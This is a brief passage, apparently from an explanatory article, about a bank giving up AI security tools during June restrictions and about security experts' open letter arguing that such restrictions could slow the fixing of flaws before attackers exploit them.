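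The bank managed that way before it had AI, but attackers may have kept theirs. Scientific American describes an open letter in which dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the June restrictions, arguing that the restrictions could slow people trying to fix flaws before hackers used them. Nobody has shown that this happened during those weeks. The argument gets stronger the longer a withdrawal lasts, because the bank would be using its old methods against newer attacks.
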